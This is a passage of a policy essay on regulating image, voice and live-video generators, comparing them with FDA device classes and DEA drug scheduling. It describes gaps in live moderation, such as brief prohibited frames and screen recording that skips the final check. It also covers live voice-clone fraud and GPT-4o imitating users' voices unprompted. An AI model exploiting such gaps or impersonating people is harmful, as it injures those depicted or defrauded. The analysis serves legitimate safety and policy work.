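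More importantly, none of the scores measures voice cloning. They rate the content of the model's answers, so a harmless answer could score well even if the model gave it in a stolen voice. Cloning and impersonation appear only in the account of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. OpenAI's testers worked on the models with the surrounding safeguards switched off, and early findings indicated that the models complied with OpenAI's policies on cloning and impersonation by default. OpenAI does not give the number of attempts or failures. The table is therefore good evidence that GPT-Live-1 answers difficult spoken requests more safely than the older model, but it does not show how well OpenAI prevents voice theft. OpenAI has since published a card for a newer version, GPT-Live-1.1, according to its *Deployment safety* page.

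### Live output reaches the viewer before the check

With an ordinary video generator, the service can inspect the whole clip before anyone sees it. This is impossible with live output because the user watches the video as the model generates it. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes how Runway, which makes video generators, redesigned its moderation for live models that it planned to release in the following months. The design has four steps.

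1. Runway checks the user's prompt and any uploaded picture or video, as it does for ordinary video, but faster.
2. If the input passes, the stream starts. While the user watches, the system sends frames to a classifier.
3. If the classifier finds prohibited content, the system halts the stream.
4. Before the user can download or share the result, Runway checks the video as a whole, since frames that look fine individually may break the rules together.

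The classifier has to be fast. Runway chose CoPE-B, which the company Zentropi made from an open-weight Google model. It has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion at a time, which makes it about as quick as a much smaller model. According to McDowell, a review takes less than half a second on average. He writes in one place that the user might see prohibited content for less than a second, and in another that the system reduces this to less than half a second.

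Some reviews could take much longer than the average, however. If nine out of ten took 0.2 seconds and the tenth took 2.5, the average would be 0.43 seconds, but some users would see prohibited material for at least 2.5 seconds. The time between samples adds to the exposure. If the system sampled one frame every half second, a forbidden picture could appear just after a sample and stay on screen for about half a second before its review began. McDowell does not say how often the system samples frames or how long the slowest reviews take.

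In Runway's tests, the input check blocked the most serious content, but borderline requests sometimes produced glimpses of prohibited material, including bare breasts, before the stream stopped. How much a glimpse matters depends on the harm. Half a second is too short for a fabricated speech, but at 24 frames a second it contains 12 pictures, and one is enough for non-consensual intimate imagery. A user can save the glimpse with a screen recorder instead of the download button, which would bypass the final check. The recording would also lack Runway's C2PA metadata, as a screenshot would.

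A service could instead delay the stream by a second or two, as broadcasters do with live programmes. That would work for people who are only watching, but those steering a scene or holding a conversation would notice the delay. OpenAI says GPT-4o answers speech in 320 milliseconds on average, so holding every answer for a half-second review would raise the average wait to 820 milliseconds. With GPT-Live, OpenAI checks speech during the conversation and can steer or interrupt a response, play a spoken warning or end the call, but it can't withdraw words the user has already heard.

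Live output also makes a new kind of fraud possible, because a live clone can answer questions. A recorded message in the daughter's voice fails as soon as her mother asks something unexpected. If a criminal can type or speak replies and a model immediately delivers them in the daughter's voice, the mother can detect the fraud only by asking something the criminal doesn't know. On a video call, the criminal could add the daughter's face. Runway's live check is a poor defence against this, since no frame of a worried young woman contains anything prohibited, and the victim sees the video even if the criminal never downloads the file. The service would have to stop the impersonation at the start by restricting whose face and voice a user can bring in.

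### Can modalities be ranked?

Which modality is riskiest depends on the harm. OpenAI said that it had tightened its rules for Sora partly because the app added motion and audio, which implied that video with sound is riskier than still images. That is plausible for fabricated events, although video, audio and text deceived almost equal shares of people in the 2020 experiment with the invented Warren scandal. For other harms, less is enough. A still picture can humiliate someone sexually, and a voice is sufficient for a fraudulent phone call, where even a realistic photograph would be useless. Ranking all modalities on a single scale would require weighing sexual humiliation against stolen savings and estimating how often each occurs.

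Generators can be partly ranked by the abuses they permit, because some outputs contain others. Anyone with a video can take a still from it or keep only the soundtrack. A generator that makes video with sound from a supplied photo and voice sample therefore ranks above an equally capable photo editor or voice cloner. Neither of those two ranks above the other, since each permits abuses that the other doesn't. The ranking also assumes that the generators give users equal control. A video generator that rejects photographs of real people may be less dangerous to the man's colleague than a simple image editor that accepts them.

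Comparing modalities by the safeguards they need is easier than comparing them by harm, because the safeguards depend on features a company can see in its own product, and it doesn't have to decide whether fraud is worse than humiliation. If users can upload a person's photo or voice, the company needs evidence of consent or a limit on whose likeness they can use. If the output changes over time, the company needs a check that follows the sequence. If people see or hear the output as the model generates it, the company can't leave the main check until the end. A product with several of these features needs the safeguards for each, so live video with a copied voice needs all of them.

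A longer list of safeguards is not necessarily stricter. A speech service with one simple rule, that users can only choose from six fixed voices and cannot upload any, restricts cloning more than a service that accepts any recording and runs several filters on it. The list also doesn't specify how well each safeguard has to work. A filter that misses about a fifth of forbidden GIFs may be tolerable if they are bloody cartoons, but not if they are sexual images of real people.

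## How do medical device classes set controls, and would that work here?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted about 1,700 types of medical device into three classes, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*. A higher class brings stricter controls. A device's class depends on what it is for and on whether regulators know of controls that would make it reasonably safe. Technical sophistication alone does not put a device in a higher class.

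### What puts a device in a class

General controls apply to every device unless a regulation exempts it. According to the FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, they include registering with the agency, following good manufacturing practice and reporting adverse events. The FDA can also order a recall or ban a device.

Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, Class I covers devices, like manual toothbrushes, for which general controls are enough to give "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Class II covers devices, like clinical mercury thermometers, that need more than general controls and for which regulators have enough information to write special controls, such as a performance standard, a patient registry or monitoring after sale.

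A device belongs in Class III if regulators can't show that either kind of control would make it reasonably safe, and if it supports life, is important for preventing serious harm to health, or may pose an unreasonable risk of injury. To get premarket approval, the manufacturer must demonstrate that its own device is safe and effective, with clinical studies where appropriate.

A dangerous device therefore faces stricter classification when its risks are poorly understood. A complicated machine can be in Class II if engineers understand how it fails and can test for those failures, while a simple implant may be in Class III if they don't. Generators would likewise be classified by whether known safeguards keep the harm acceptably low. Greater realism would matter only if it defeated one of those safeguards or added a harm they didn't cover.

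The FDA judges a device's intended use mainly from the manufacturer's proposed labelling. If a senior official thinks people are likely to use the device in another, harmful way, the official can require a statement about that use on the label. This approach would do little for image generators, because no company markets a photo editor for making fake nudes of colleagues, and someone who wants to use it that way will ignore a warning.

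Device law also assesses safety for the people meant to use the device, and weighs the benefit to health against the risk of injury or illness. A patient usually gets both the benefit and the risk, but when the man edits his colleague's photograph to get the picture he wants, she bears the harm. Similar rules for generators would have to count foreseeable misuse and harm to people who never used the product.

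### How a new device reaches the market

By default, any type of device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 is in Class III. Most manufacturers avoid this through the 510(k) process, in which they show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device that is legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

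A manufacturer with no suitable predicate can make a De Novo request. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the agency grants the request if general controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. The FDA then publishes any special controls for the new type of device, and later manufacturers can use the first device as a predicate. A similar process for generators would make the controls on the first approved face editor a minimum for its competitors. If both services obeyed the law, the man could no longer get around one's rules by switching to the other.

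Few devices go through premarket approval. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review of the 510(k) process requested by the FDA, found that about 1% of devices entered the US market through premarket approval and about a third through 510(k), while 67% were exempt from any review before sale. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) reports that 98% of the devices that do need review go through 510(k). A company that cited "FDA-style rules" for generators might therefore mean clinical-trial levels of proof, or only a comparison with a product already on sale.

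### How far chains of equivalence can drift

A predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an older device, which the FDA had compared with one older still. Expert panels had considered the risks of each type of device, but the Institute of Medicine committee found that neither they nor the FDA had systematically assessed the clinical safety of the individual devices at the start of these chains. The committee concluded that clearance was not a finding that a device was safe or effective, and recommended replacing the process. According to the Institute of Medicine, Congress had intended 510(k) only as a temporary measure to help with the huge task of classifying the devices already on sale.

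Small differences can add up along a chain. Suppose each new device fails 5% more often than its predicate, a difference too small for the manufacturer's tests to detect. After 15 steps, the failure rate has roughly doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08), although every comparison found the two devices equivalent. The FDA raised a related concern in 1986, warning in its *Premarket Notification Review Program* that judging equivalence too broadly would let devices with new or different risks reach the market without adequate control.

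The agency has rarely found that new technology makes a device non-equivalent. About 15% of the Class II and III submissions it decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 involved new technological characteristics, and it found 99.5% of those equivalent. That figure may make the agency look more lenient than it was, because it leaves out any submissions that manufacturers withdrew because they expected to fail.

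Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, counted 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 that the FDA considered capable of causing serious health problems or death. Of the recalled devices, 71% had come through 510(k) and 19% through premarket approval. Many devices capable of serious harm had therefore come through a route designed mainly for moderate risks. These shares don't show that the average 510(k) device is more dangerous, because far more devices take that route. Devices with premarket approval made up 19% of the recalled devices but only about 1% of those entering the market, which is unsurprising because they are the riskiest kind.

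More recently, *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) traced the predicates of 510(k) devices that were subject to the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices with identified predicates, 44% had relied on a predicate with a recall of the same class. Compared with matched devices, the recalled ones were about six times as likely to have used a predicate whose serious recall was already known when the FDA cleared them. This association is what the critics would predict, though it doesn't prove that the later devices inherited a fault. The law allows manufacturers to use a recalled device as a predicate unless the FDA has taken it off the market or a court has ruled against it, so a manufacturer's own recall doesn't make it ineligible.

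The FDA and the device industry disagreed with the recommendation to abandon 510(k), according to FDAnews' *IOM* (2011). The FDA defends the process in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, reporting that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices are recalled each year in the two more serious recall classes. The agency has also stopped manufacturers from using 1,758 devices as predicates, 84% of them since 2012. The average submission has more than doubled in length since 2009, to over 1,000 pages.

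An annual recall rate can understate the problem over a device's lifetime. If 2% of devices had a recall each year, independently of earlier recalls, about 18% would have at least one within ten years. But many of those recalls would be for less serious faults, and the Institute of Medicine committee thought recalls were a poor measure of safety. Despite its criticism, the committee did not believe unsafe devices were causing a public-health crisis, and it thought long clinical use gave some confidence in the older ones. Shapiro defends equivalence as the right approach for most devices. The evidence supports using it for familiar products with a good record, but it is a weak basis for trusting a product whose predecessors nobody tested properly.

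### System cards also compare a model with its predecessor

OpenAI makes a similar comparison when it tests a new model against an old one, as it did with Images 2.5 and GPT-Live-1. If the new model keeps the old model's safeguards and lets through no more forbidden output on the same prompts, the company has some reason to call it equally safe. The public learns little from this comparison if the old model was not safe enough, or if people use the new one for different things.

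OpenAI has one advantage over many device manufacturers because it tested the models at the start of its comparisons. But it also chooses the prompts, judges the results and decides whether to release the model, whereas a device manufacturer has to convince an agency that can refuse. The drift in the 5% example could happen with generators too. A company could avoid it by testing each new model against a fixed limit as well as against its predecessor.

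Device law's test of whether new technology raises different safety questions would also be useful here. Suppose a company adds animation to an image generator and argues that its filters worked well on the previous version. The company would still need new evidence for the animated output, because the order of the frames raises a different safety question. OpenAI tested GIFs separately for Images 2.6, but no equivalence rule required it to do so or set a minimum recall for the filter.

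### Approving updates in advance

A full review of every update would be too slow for generators because they change so often. The FDA aims to decide De Novo requests within 150 review days, not counting time spent waiting for more information. OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September 2026 and Images 2.6 in November.

The FDA has had to deal with frequent updates to medical AI, and its solution is the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer get approval for future changes along with the original device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan has three parts:

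1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing each change, including the results it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA's August 2025 version of the guidance keeps this structure.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another submission, but the device must stay within its intended use. A company that departs from the plan will generally be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize. If a competitor claims equivalence to a device with such a plan, the FDA uses the version it originally reviewed as the predicate, the device against which it compares the competitor's. A version updated under the plan can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared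 it in a later submission.

A plan for a photo editor might allow the company to retrain the model so that it preserves faces and colours better. Before each release, the company would run a fixed set of attack prompts and a fresh set written by outsiders. The update could go ahead only if at most 1% of these prompts led to forbidden output reaching the user, and the filters blocked at most 5% of harmless edits. Adding video would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

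Such a plan would turn the figures that companies already publish into conditions of release. It would need an emergency exception so that a company that discovers a new way around its filter can tighten the filter that night. The plan could still require full tests before the company loosens the filter. These plans work only for changes that someone can foresee and test, which is why the FDA recommends that they contain a limited number of specific changes.

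### A rule with two factors

Regulators have also tried to classify medical software by its consequences. In *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, classifies software by both the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role the software's output plays in their care.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
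|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the greatest potential impact. The table is equivalent to adding two scores. The condition scores 2 if it is critical, 1 if serious and 0 if non-serious, and the output's role scores from 2 for treating or diagnosing to 0 for informing. The total is the category, with a minimum of I.

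In one of its examples, the forum puts software that decides whether a skin lesion is malignant in Category IV, because the disease may be fatal and the output is a diagnosis. Another example, for the same disease, is software that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth to supplement the other information a doctor uses. The forum puts this in Category III. The software's technology doesn't affect its category. If a manufacturer intends its software for several conditions, the most serious one determines the category. The forum presents the matrix as a common vocabulary. The matrix has no legal force of its own, but the FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* includes it as a way to identify risk more clearly.

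A generator company could copy the form of this rule, but the results would depend heavily on which factors it chose. Suppose it scored realism and the user's control over whose likeness appears, each from 0 to 2, and added the scores. A crude tool for making sexual drawings of a colleague would score 0 for realism and 2 for control, which puts it in Category II. A model that made photorealistic images of imaginary people but didn't let the user choose a face would score 2 for realism and 0 for control, so it would also be in Category II. Adding the scores lets low realism offset high control, even though realism barely matters to sexual humiliation. The medical matrix avoids this problem because both of its factors contribute to the same thing, harm to the patient if the output is wrong.

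### Classifying three generators

To apply the three device classes to generators, suppose a regulator wants reasonable assurance of safety for users and for the people a generator depicts or deceives. Suppose also that the regulator's general controls require every service to attach provenance signals, accept abuse reports and ban repeat offenders.

An image generator that turns written descriptions into cartoons, accepts no uploads and blocks the names of real people would fit in Class I. Users can hardly ever make it depict a private person of their choice, so the general controls should be enough. The input restrictions make it safe, not the cartoon style. If the product began turning uploaded selfies into cartoons, a user could upload someone else's photograph and make a recognisable sexual drawing of that person, so the regulator should move it to a higher class.

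A photo editor that accepts real faces belongs in Class II, at least for sexual imagery. General controls act mostly after the harm, but known special controls act before it. The regulator could require the service to check the prompt and photograph together, compare the result of a long series of edits with the original upload, and keep its rate of unsafe outputs below a set maximum. Testers can measure whether these controls work, but the controls would still let the man put his colleague in a hotel bar without her consent. The regulator could accept that remaining harm or require evidence of consent whenever a user moves an identifiable person into a new scene. Putting every photo editor in Class III because of that harm would impose the heaviest burden on people who only want to retouch their holiday pictures.

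A voice cloner that accepts any recording should start in Class III. Its safety depends almost entirely on a consent check, since content filters don't catch voice theft. The company might ask the speaker to read a randomly chosen sentence aloud and compare that voice with the sample, but a criminal could try to pass the check with a clone from another service. Until the company showed that its check withstood such attempts, the regulator wouldn't have enough information to write a special control. If the company did show this, the regulator could require the check and move voice cloners to Class II, as the FDA can do with devices.

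OpenAI's 2023 speech service, which offered only six preset voices, would fit in Class II, with the ban on uploads as its special control. If OpenAI had opened the same model to any recording, it would be in Class III. Realism doesn't predict the class either. A generator that made only flawless landscape photographs could be in Class I, while the voice cloner would be in Class III even though listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues correctly identified most of the cloned clips they heard.

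Two regulators might still disagree about the photo editor, because "reasonable assurance" is a judgement with no numerical cutoff. This makes it a less precise trigger for stricter controls than a capability threshold could be. Its advantage is that an agency outside the company makes the judgement and publishes the resulting controls, which apply to every product of that type.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

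Several researchers have considered whether governments should regulate AI models in this way, though mostly with general-purpose models in mind. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2023), a British research organisation, argued in *Safe before sale* that regulators should learn from the FDA's oversight of risky medical products. It wanted developers to have to prove that their models are safe, and evaluations to continue throughout a model's life. The AI Now Institute (2024), an American policy research group, emphasised in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* that the FDA's power to keep a product off the market gives companies a strong reason to produce evidence. The FDA also requires products to be effective as well as safe, and the institute noted that it is difficult to decide what "effective" means for an AI system.

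In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) are more sceptical. They argue that approval rules would fit the most advanced models poorly if governments applied them simplistically, for four reasons. The product is hard to define. Nobody can attach reliable probabilities to some of the harms. Risks can spread from one system or user to others. And many companies and people may contribute to building and using a single system.

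These objections have less force for a narrow generator than for a general-purpose model. A regulator can define a voice cloner by what it accepts and produces, and its main harms, such as fraud and impersonation, are familiar. A medical device normally has a manufacturer responsible for the finished product. But with a voice cloner, one company may train the model, another may build a calling app on it and a third may run the consent check, so a regulator would still have to decide which of the three needed approval. The product is also harder to define when a company adds voice cloning to a general assistant that already writes, draws and makes video. Under the medical software forum's rule, the riskiest intended use would determine the category for the whole assistant. Classifying each function separately would let the company offer low-risk drawing features while it waited for approval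 of the voice cloner.

Approval also has drawbacks. The FDA argues that unnecessarily strict oversight delays useful devices and takes staff away from risky or novel ones. The Institute of Medicine committee found that shortages of money, staff and technical resources persistently hindered the agency's efforts to write guidance and standards. A regulator of generators would face the same shortages, and its rules would cover products that change faster. It would therefore have a strong reason to require full premarket approval only for uses such as open voice cloning and rely on published controls for the rest.

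## How does drug scheduling set controls, and would that work here?

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, with Schedule I the strictest, based on how likely people are to abuse them, whether they have an accepted medical use, and how dependent users become. Medical device classes instead depend on whether known controls make a product safe enough. Debates about generators also involve abuse and legitimate use, so drug scheduling is a natural comparison.

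### What puts a drug in a schedule

The table summarises the findings officials must make under the U.S. Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024), with an example for each schedule.

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Dependence or safety | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety, even under medical supervision | Heroin |
| II | High | Yes, perhaps with severe restrictions | Abuse may lead to severe dependence | Fentanyl |
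| III | Less than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Anabolic steroids |
| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited compared with III | Phenobarbital |
| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited compared with IV | Cough medicine with a little codeine |

Schedules I and II both require a high potential for abuse, so the main difference between them is accepted medical use. Fentanyl, a powerful opioid, is in Schedule II because doctors use it to treat pain. LSD has no accepted medical use and is in Schedule I. A drug's strength therefore doesn't determine its schedule, and under a similar law a generator's realism wouldn't either.

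The criteria are loose. No number defines a "high" potential for abuse, and each schedule from III to V is defined by comparison with stricter ones. Read literally, the criteria also leave no schedule for a drug with little potential for abuse and no medical use.

Officials must consider eight factors, to which the law assigns no weights. Four concern abuse and its consequences: the drug's potential for abuse, the history and current pattern of abuse, how widespread and serious that abuse is, and the risk to public health. The others are the drug's pharmacological effect, the state of scientific knowledge about it, the dependence it causes, and whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug that is already controlled.

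Congress can schedule a drug by passing a law, without making any of these findings. Otherwise the decision belongs to the Attorney General, who has delegated it to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the agency that enforces the Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), the DEA must first get a scientific and medical evaluation, which the FDA prepares. The FDA's scientific findings bind the DEA, and if the FDA recommends against controlling a drug, the DEA can't schedule it. By contrast, a company that assesses its own model makes both the findings and the decision about controls.

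### What each schedule requires

The U.S. Code's *Registration of Manufacturers, Distributors, and Dispensers of Controlled Substances* (2023) requires anyone who makes, distributes or dispenses a controlled drug to register with the DEA, but exempts patients. The aim is a closed system, in which registered handlers can account for a drug until it reaches a patient or someone destroys it. Handlers count their stock every two years, record what they receive and supply, and report suspicious orders, such as unusually large or frequent ones.

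Other controls rise unevenly through the five schedules, and the biggest change for handlers comes between Schedules II and III. The DEA sets production quotas for drugs in Schedules I and II, both nationally and for each manufacturer. To receive these drugs, a handler generally has to submit a written order, and the DEA gets a copy. Manufacturers and distributors must keep the drugs in a safe, steel cabinet or vault that meets set specifications.

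For patients, the biggest change comes between Schedules I and II, because a Schedule I drug is legal only in federally approved research. Patients can get drugs in Schedules II to IV only by prescription or directly from a practitioner. The Act allows the supply of Schedule V drugs for a medical purpose without a prescription, though other laws usually require one.

### Drugs that nobody has listed yet

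Chemists can slightly alter a banned molecule to make a new drug that isn't on any list. For such cases, the Act lets the DEA temporarily put a drug in Schedule I after 30 days' notice if it finds an imminent hazard to public safety. The DEA has to consider only the pattern and extent of abuse and the risk to public health. The order lasts two years, can be extended for a third, and can't be reviewed by courts. Between March 2011 and January 2020, the DEA used this power on 74 synthetic drugs, 17 of them similar to fentanyl.

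The Act's rule on analogues covers some new drugs without a scheduling order. According to the Congressional Research Service, an unapproved and unlisted drug counts as an analogue if its structure is substantially similar to that of a Schedule I or II drug, or if its actual or intended effect is at least substantially similar. If the drug is meant for human consumption, the law treats it like a Schedule I drug. Prosecutors must prove all this in court, which the Justice Department says can be burdensome.

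A seller can't escape the rule just by leaving human consumption off the label. Courts can also consider the price, the marketing and what the seller knew. This approach would suit generators better than the FDA's reliance on a manufacturer's proposed labelling, because the developer of an app that undresses photographs could not avoid control by calling it an art tool.

For fentanyl, the government went further and controlled a whole class of chemicals. The DEA (2017) gave notice on 29 December 2017 that it intended to schedule "fentanyl-related substances", and issued a temporary order 39 days later. Congress extended the order several times and made the control permanent in July 2025. The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) defines the class by five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, such as replacing a particular chemical group with another of the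 same family. A substance with any of these changes is in Schedule I even if the DEA has never listed it, unless officials have scheduled it separately.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), the class of fentanyl-related substances contains thousands of chemicals, and nobody knows the effects of many of them. A health official testified in 2020 that making separate findings for each chemical was not feasible, but Congress didn't need findings to control the whole class.

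A definition based on structure can include harmless chemicals. In 1985 the DEA temporarily scheduled two fentanyl analogues, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, which it later found to be "essentially inactive". Such a definition also misses dangerous opioids with a different structure. A 2019 bill would instead have covered drugs that activate the mu opioid receptor, the target of morphine. That is closer to what makes the drugs dangerous, but prosecutors would have had to prove that each drug had this effect.

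Rules for AI models face the same choice. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although the developer can contest this. People can determine training compute, like chemical structure, before they know what harm the product does, but it is a poor indicator of whether a model can copy a voice.

A narrower rule might cover every product that lets users upload a voice sample for cloning. Inspectors could check for that feature before release, without waiting for someone to be defrauded. But the rule would include cloners too crude to fool anyone, and it would miss GPT-4o, which sometimes imitated users' voices despite having no upload button. A rule covering any model whose speech listeners mistake for a particular person's would avoid both errors, but each model would need listening tests.

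Whether to control a whole class in advance depends largely on the burden of including harmless members. Few people need an untested relative of fentanyl, though a defendant caught with an inactive one could face a long sentence. A similarly broad rule for every model that accepts a face would burden far more legitimate users, because many people use photo editors.

### Do the schedules match the harm?

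The best-known attempt to compare drugs by harm is *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010), for which experts scored 20 drugs in a one-day workshop. They used 16 criteria, nine for harm to the user, such as death and dependence, and seven for harm to others, such as crime and damage to families. On each criterion, the most harmful drug scored 100, and zero meant no harm. The experts then weighted the criteria by importance and added each drug's weighted scores.

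Alcohol scored highest for harm, with 72 points out of 100, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Tobacco scored 26, cannabis 20 and LSD 7. The researchers concluded that existing drug classes had little relation to the evidence of harm. US law has similar mismatches. Heroin and LSD are both in Schedule I, and the Controlled Substances Act excludes alcohol and tobacco. This is partly because the schedules aren't based on harm alone. Heroin and LSD are together because US law recognises no medical use for either.

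The ranking depends heavily on the weight given to harm to others, which accounted for 46 of alcohol's 72 points. On harm to users alone, alcohol scores 26, well below crack at 37, heroin at 34 and methamphetamine at 32. The group set the weights by judgement, and another group could reasonably choose different ones. A ranking of generators would also depend on the weights given to different harms.

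Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) argued in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* that harm rankings should not determine a drug's schedule. Rolles and Measham (2011) objected in *Questioning the method and utility of ranking drug harms in drug policy* that the scores mix harm from drugs with harm from drug policy. A drug may cause little harm because strict laws keep it scarce, or extra harm because users have to buy it from criminals. Similarly, a voice cloner may attract few complaints because its consent check is working, so a low number of complaints is not a reason to remove the check.

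### How slowly a classification changes

Congress put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970, and the DEA refused a petition to reconsider that classification in 2016. President Biden ordered a review in October 2022, and the Justice Department proposed a move to Schedule III in May 2024. The Congressional Research Service describes that pace as relatively quick. Plaintiffs in a 2019 court case documented that petitions to reclassify drugs took about nine years on average.

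On 23 April 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it was placing FDA-approved marijuana products and those covered by a state medical licence in Schedule III. It relied on a power to carry out treaty obligations, which lets the Attorney General choose a schedule without the usual findings or hearing. A separate hearing on rescheduling marijuana more broadly began on 29 June. The DEA had filed its final brief by 9 November, according to *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing* (Angell, 2026).

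As of early December 2026, federal law places marijuana from a qualifying medical business in Schedule III but keeps marijuana sold for recreation in Schedule I. Schedule III status also brings new federal requirements. The DEA began approving more than 900 medical dispensaries in October (Zimmermann, 2026, *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*), and by 20 November cannabis companies had sued over the requirements (Angell, 2026, *Cannabis companies sue DEA over rescheduling requirements*). Jackson (2026) argues in *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended* that the rules make sense for a pharmaceutical drug but not for cannabis.

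Controls can tighten much faster than they loosen. The DEA put thousands of fentanyl-related chemicals in Schedule I in 39 days, while marijuana stayed there for more than 55 years before it was even partly removed. The DEA can use its emergency power only to add controls, and the 2025 fentanyl law provides no quick way to lift them from a chemical that proves harmless.

This would be a serious problem for generators, because the models and their safeguards change within months. If a company developed a reliable consent check for voice cloning, a regulator should be able to relax the controls soon afterwards. An expiry date would help but wouldn't guarantee a new review of the evidence, since Congress repeatedly extended the temporary fentanyl order.

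### The burden on research

Schedule I restrictions can also help keep a drug in that category. A drug stays there partly because it has no accepted medical use, but the restrictions make it harder to do the research that might establish one. For more than 50 years, the DEA registered only one farm to grow marijuana for research, and scientists complained about the quality and quantity of its crop. By March 2023, the agency had registered seven manufacturers. The Congressional Research Service notes that barriers to research also make it harder to disprove false claims about a drug's benefits.

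The 2025 fentanyl law eased some of these rules for all Schedule I drugs. Scientists already registered to study a Schedule I or II drug can begin certain federally funded or FDA-authorised studies of a different Schedule I drug 30 days after notifying the DEA. The DEA has 45 days to register applicants who have no registration or begin proceedings to refuse them. If the government adds a drug to Schedule I while a registered Schedule I researcher is studying it, the researcher can continue the work while the new application is pending.

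A law that limited voice cloning to approved studies would need similar provisions from the start. Listening tests like the one by Barrington and colleagues require cloned voices, detector developers need new fakes for training, and outside testers have to attack a model to learn whether its safeguards work. A 30-day wait would delay this work without delaying criminals who have an unregistered copy of a model.

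### Scheduling a generator

Suppose Congress wrote a similar law for generators. Abuse potential would mean how readily people could use a product to harm someone, judged from attack tests and from cases of actual abuse. Accepted use would mean a legitimate purpose that the product serves well. Dependence matters for a voice companion but hardly at all for a photo editor, so the law would need to replace it with something like the severity of harm to the victim. The results might look like this:

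| Product | Potential for abuse | Accepted use | Likely schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| App sold for undressing photographs of real people | High | None | I |
| Voice cloner that accepts any recording | High | Dubbing, or preserving a patient's voice | II |
| General photo editor that accepts faces | Disputed | Retouching and design | III or IV |
| Speech service with six preset voices | Low | Narration | V or none |

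The undressing app belongs in Schedule I even if its pictures look crude, because it has no legitimate purpose to weigh against the abuse. Scheduling handles this case better than a rule based on realism would. The voice cloner started in the top device class, but its legitimate uses keep it out of the top schedule. Assigning it a schedule still wouldn't establish whether its consent check worked.

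The photo editor is hard to place because its potential for abuse depends on whether officials look at the rate of abuse or the number of attempts. If one in 100,000 of OpenAI's 4 billion weekly images came from an abusive request, that would be 40,000 attempts. A small voice cloner with 10,000 requests a week, a tenth of them abusive, would receive 1,000. The image service would have 40 times as many attempts as the cloner, despite a far lower rate of abuse. Drug law requires officials to consider both a drug's potential for abuse and the extent of actual abuse, but doesn't specify which matters more.

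The company that runs the model would register as the manufacturer, and a business that builds a calling app on it would register as a distributor or dispenser. Ordinary users would not register, just as patients do not. If a voice cloner were in Schedule II, a speech therapist could authorise a copy of a patient's voice, much as a doctor writes a prescription. The duty to report suspicious orders would also transfer well, because a customer who suddenly clones hundreds of voices resembles a pharmacy that places unusually large orders.

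Keeping records would be more intrusive than it is for drugs. A pharmacy can account for its stock by counting tablets, but a full log of an image editor's work would contain photographs of people who had never used the service. Anyone who stole the log would have the material needed to abuse them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The closed system works because drugs are physical. If someone steals 1,000 tablets, the next inventory should be 1,000 short, but copying a model's file leaves the original in place, so no inventory will reveal the theft. A tablet also works only once, while a copied model can keep producing images indefinitely. Quotas and vaults therefore offer little protection once a copy is outside the company's control, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can produce images without registering as a drug manufacturer must.

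These controls make more sense for a model that runs only on a company's servers, where the company can count requests and cut off customers. Even there, quotas would work better against harms that require many outputs. A limit of three cloned voices a month might hinder a fraud operation that impersonates hundreds of people, but a similar limit on images would not stop a man who wants a single sexual image of his colleague.

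Drug law can put products containing the same substance in different schedules. It schedules codeine products by their dose and other ingredients, and now schedules marijuana products by who sells them. Regulators could likewise schedule products built on OpenAI's Voice Engine by whether customers can upload recordings. Device classes would also let them make this distinction.

That approach fails for a photo editor, because the permitted and forbidden uses occur in the same product. The same customer can retouch a holiday picture and then try to undress a colleague in a photo. Doctors handle mixed uses by prescribing a drug in advance for a particular patient and purpose, but nobody could write prescriptions for billions of images a week. The service would have to judge each request automatically, and a schedule wouldn't set how many abusive requests its filters are allowed to miss.

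## How precisely do lab policies and laws say what triggers stricter controls?

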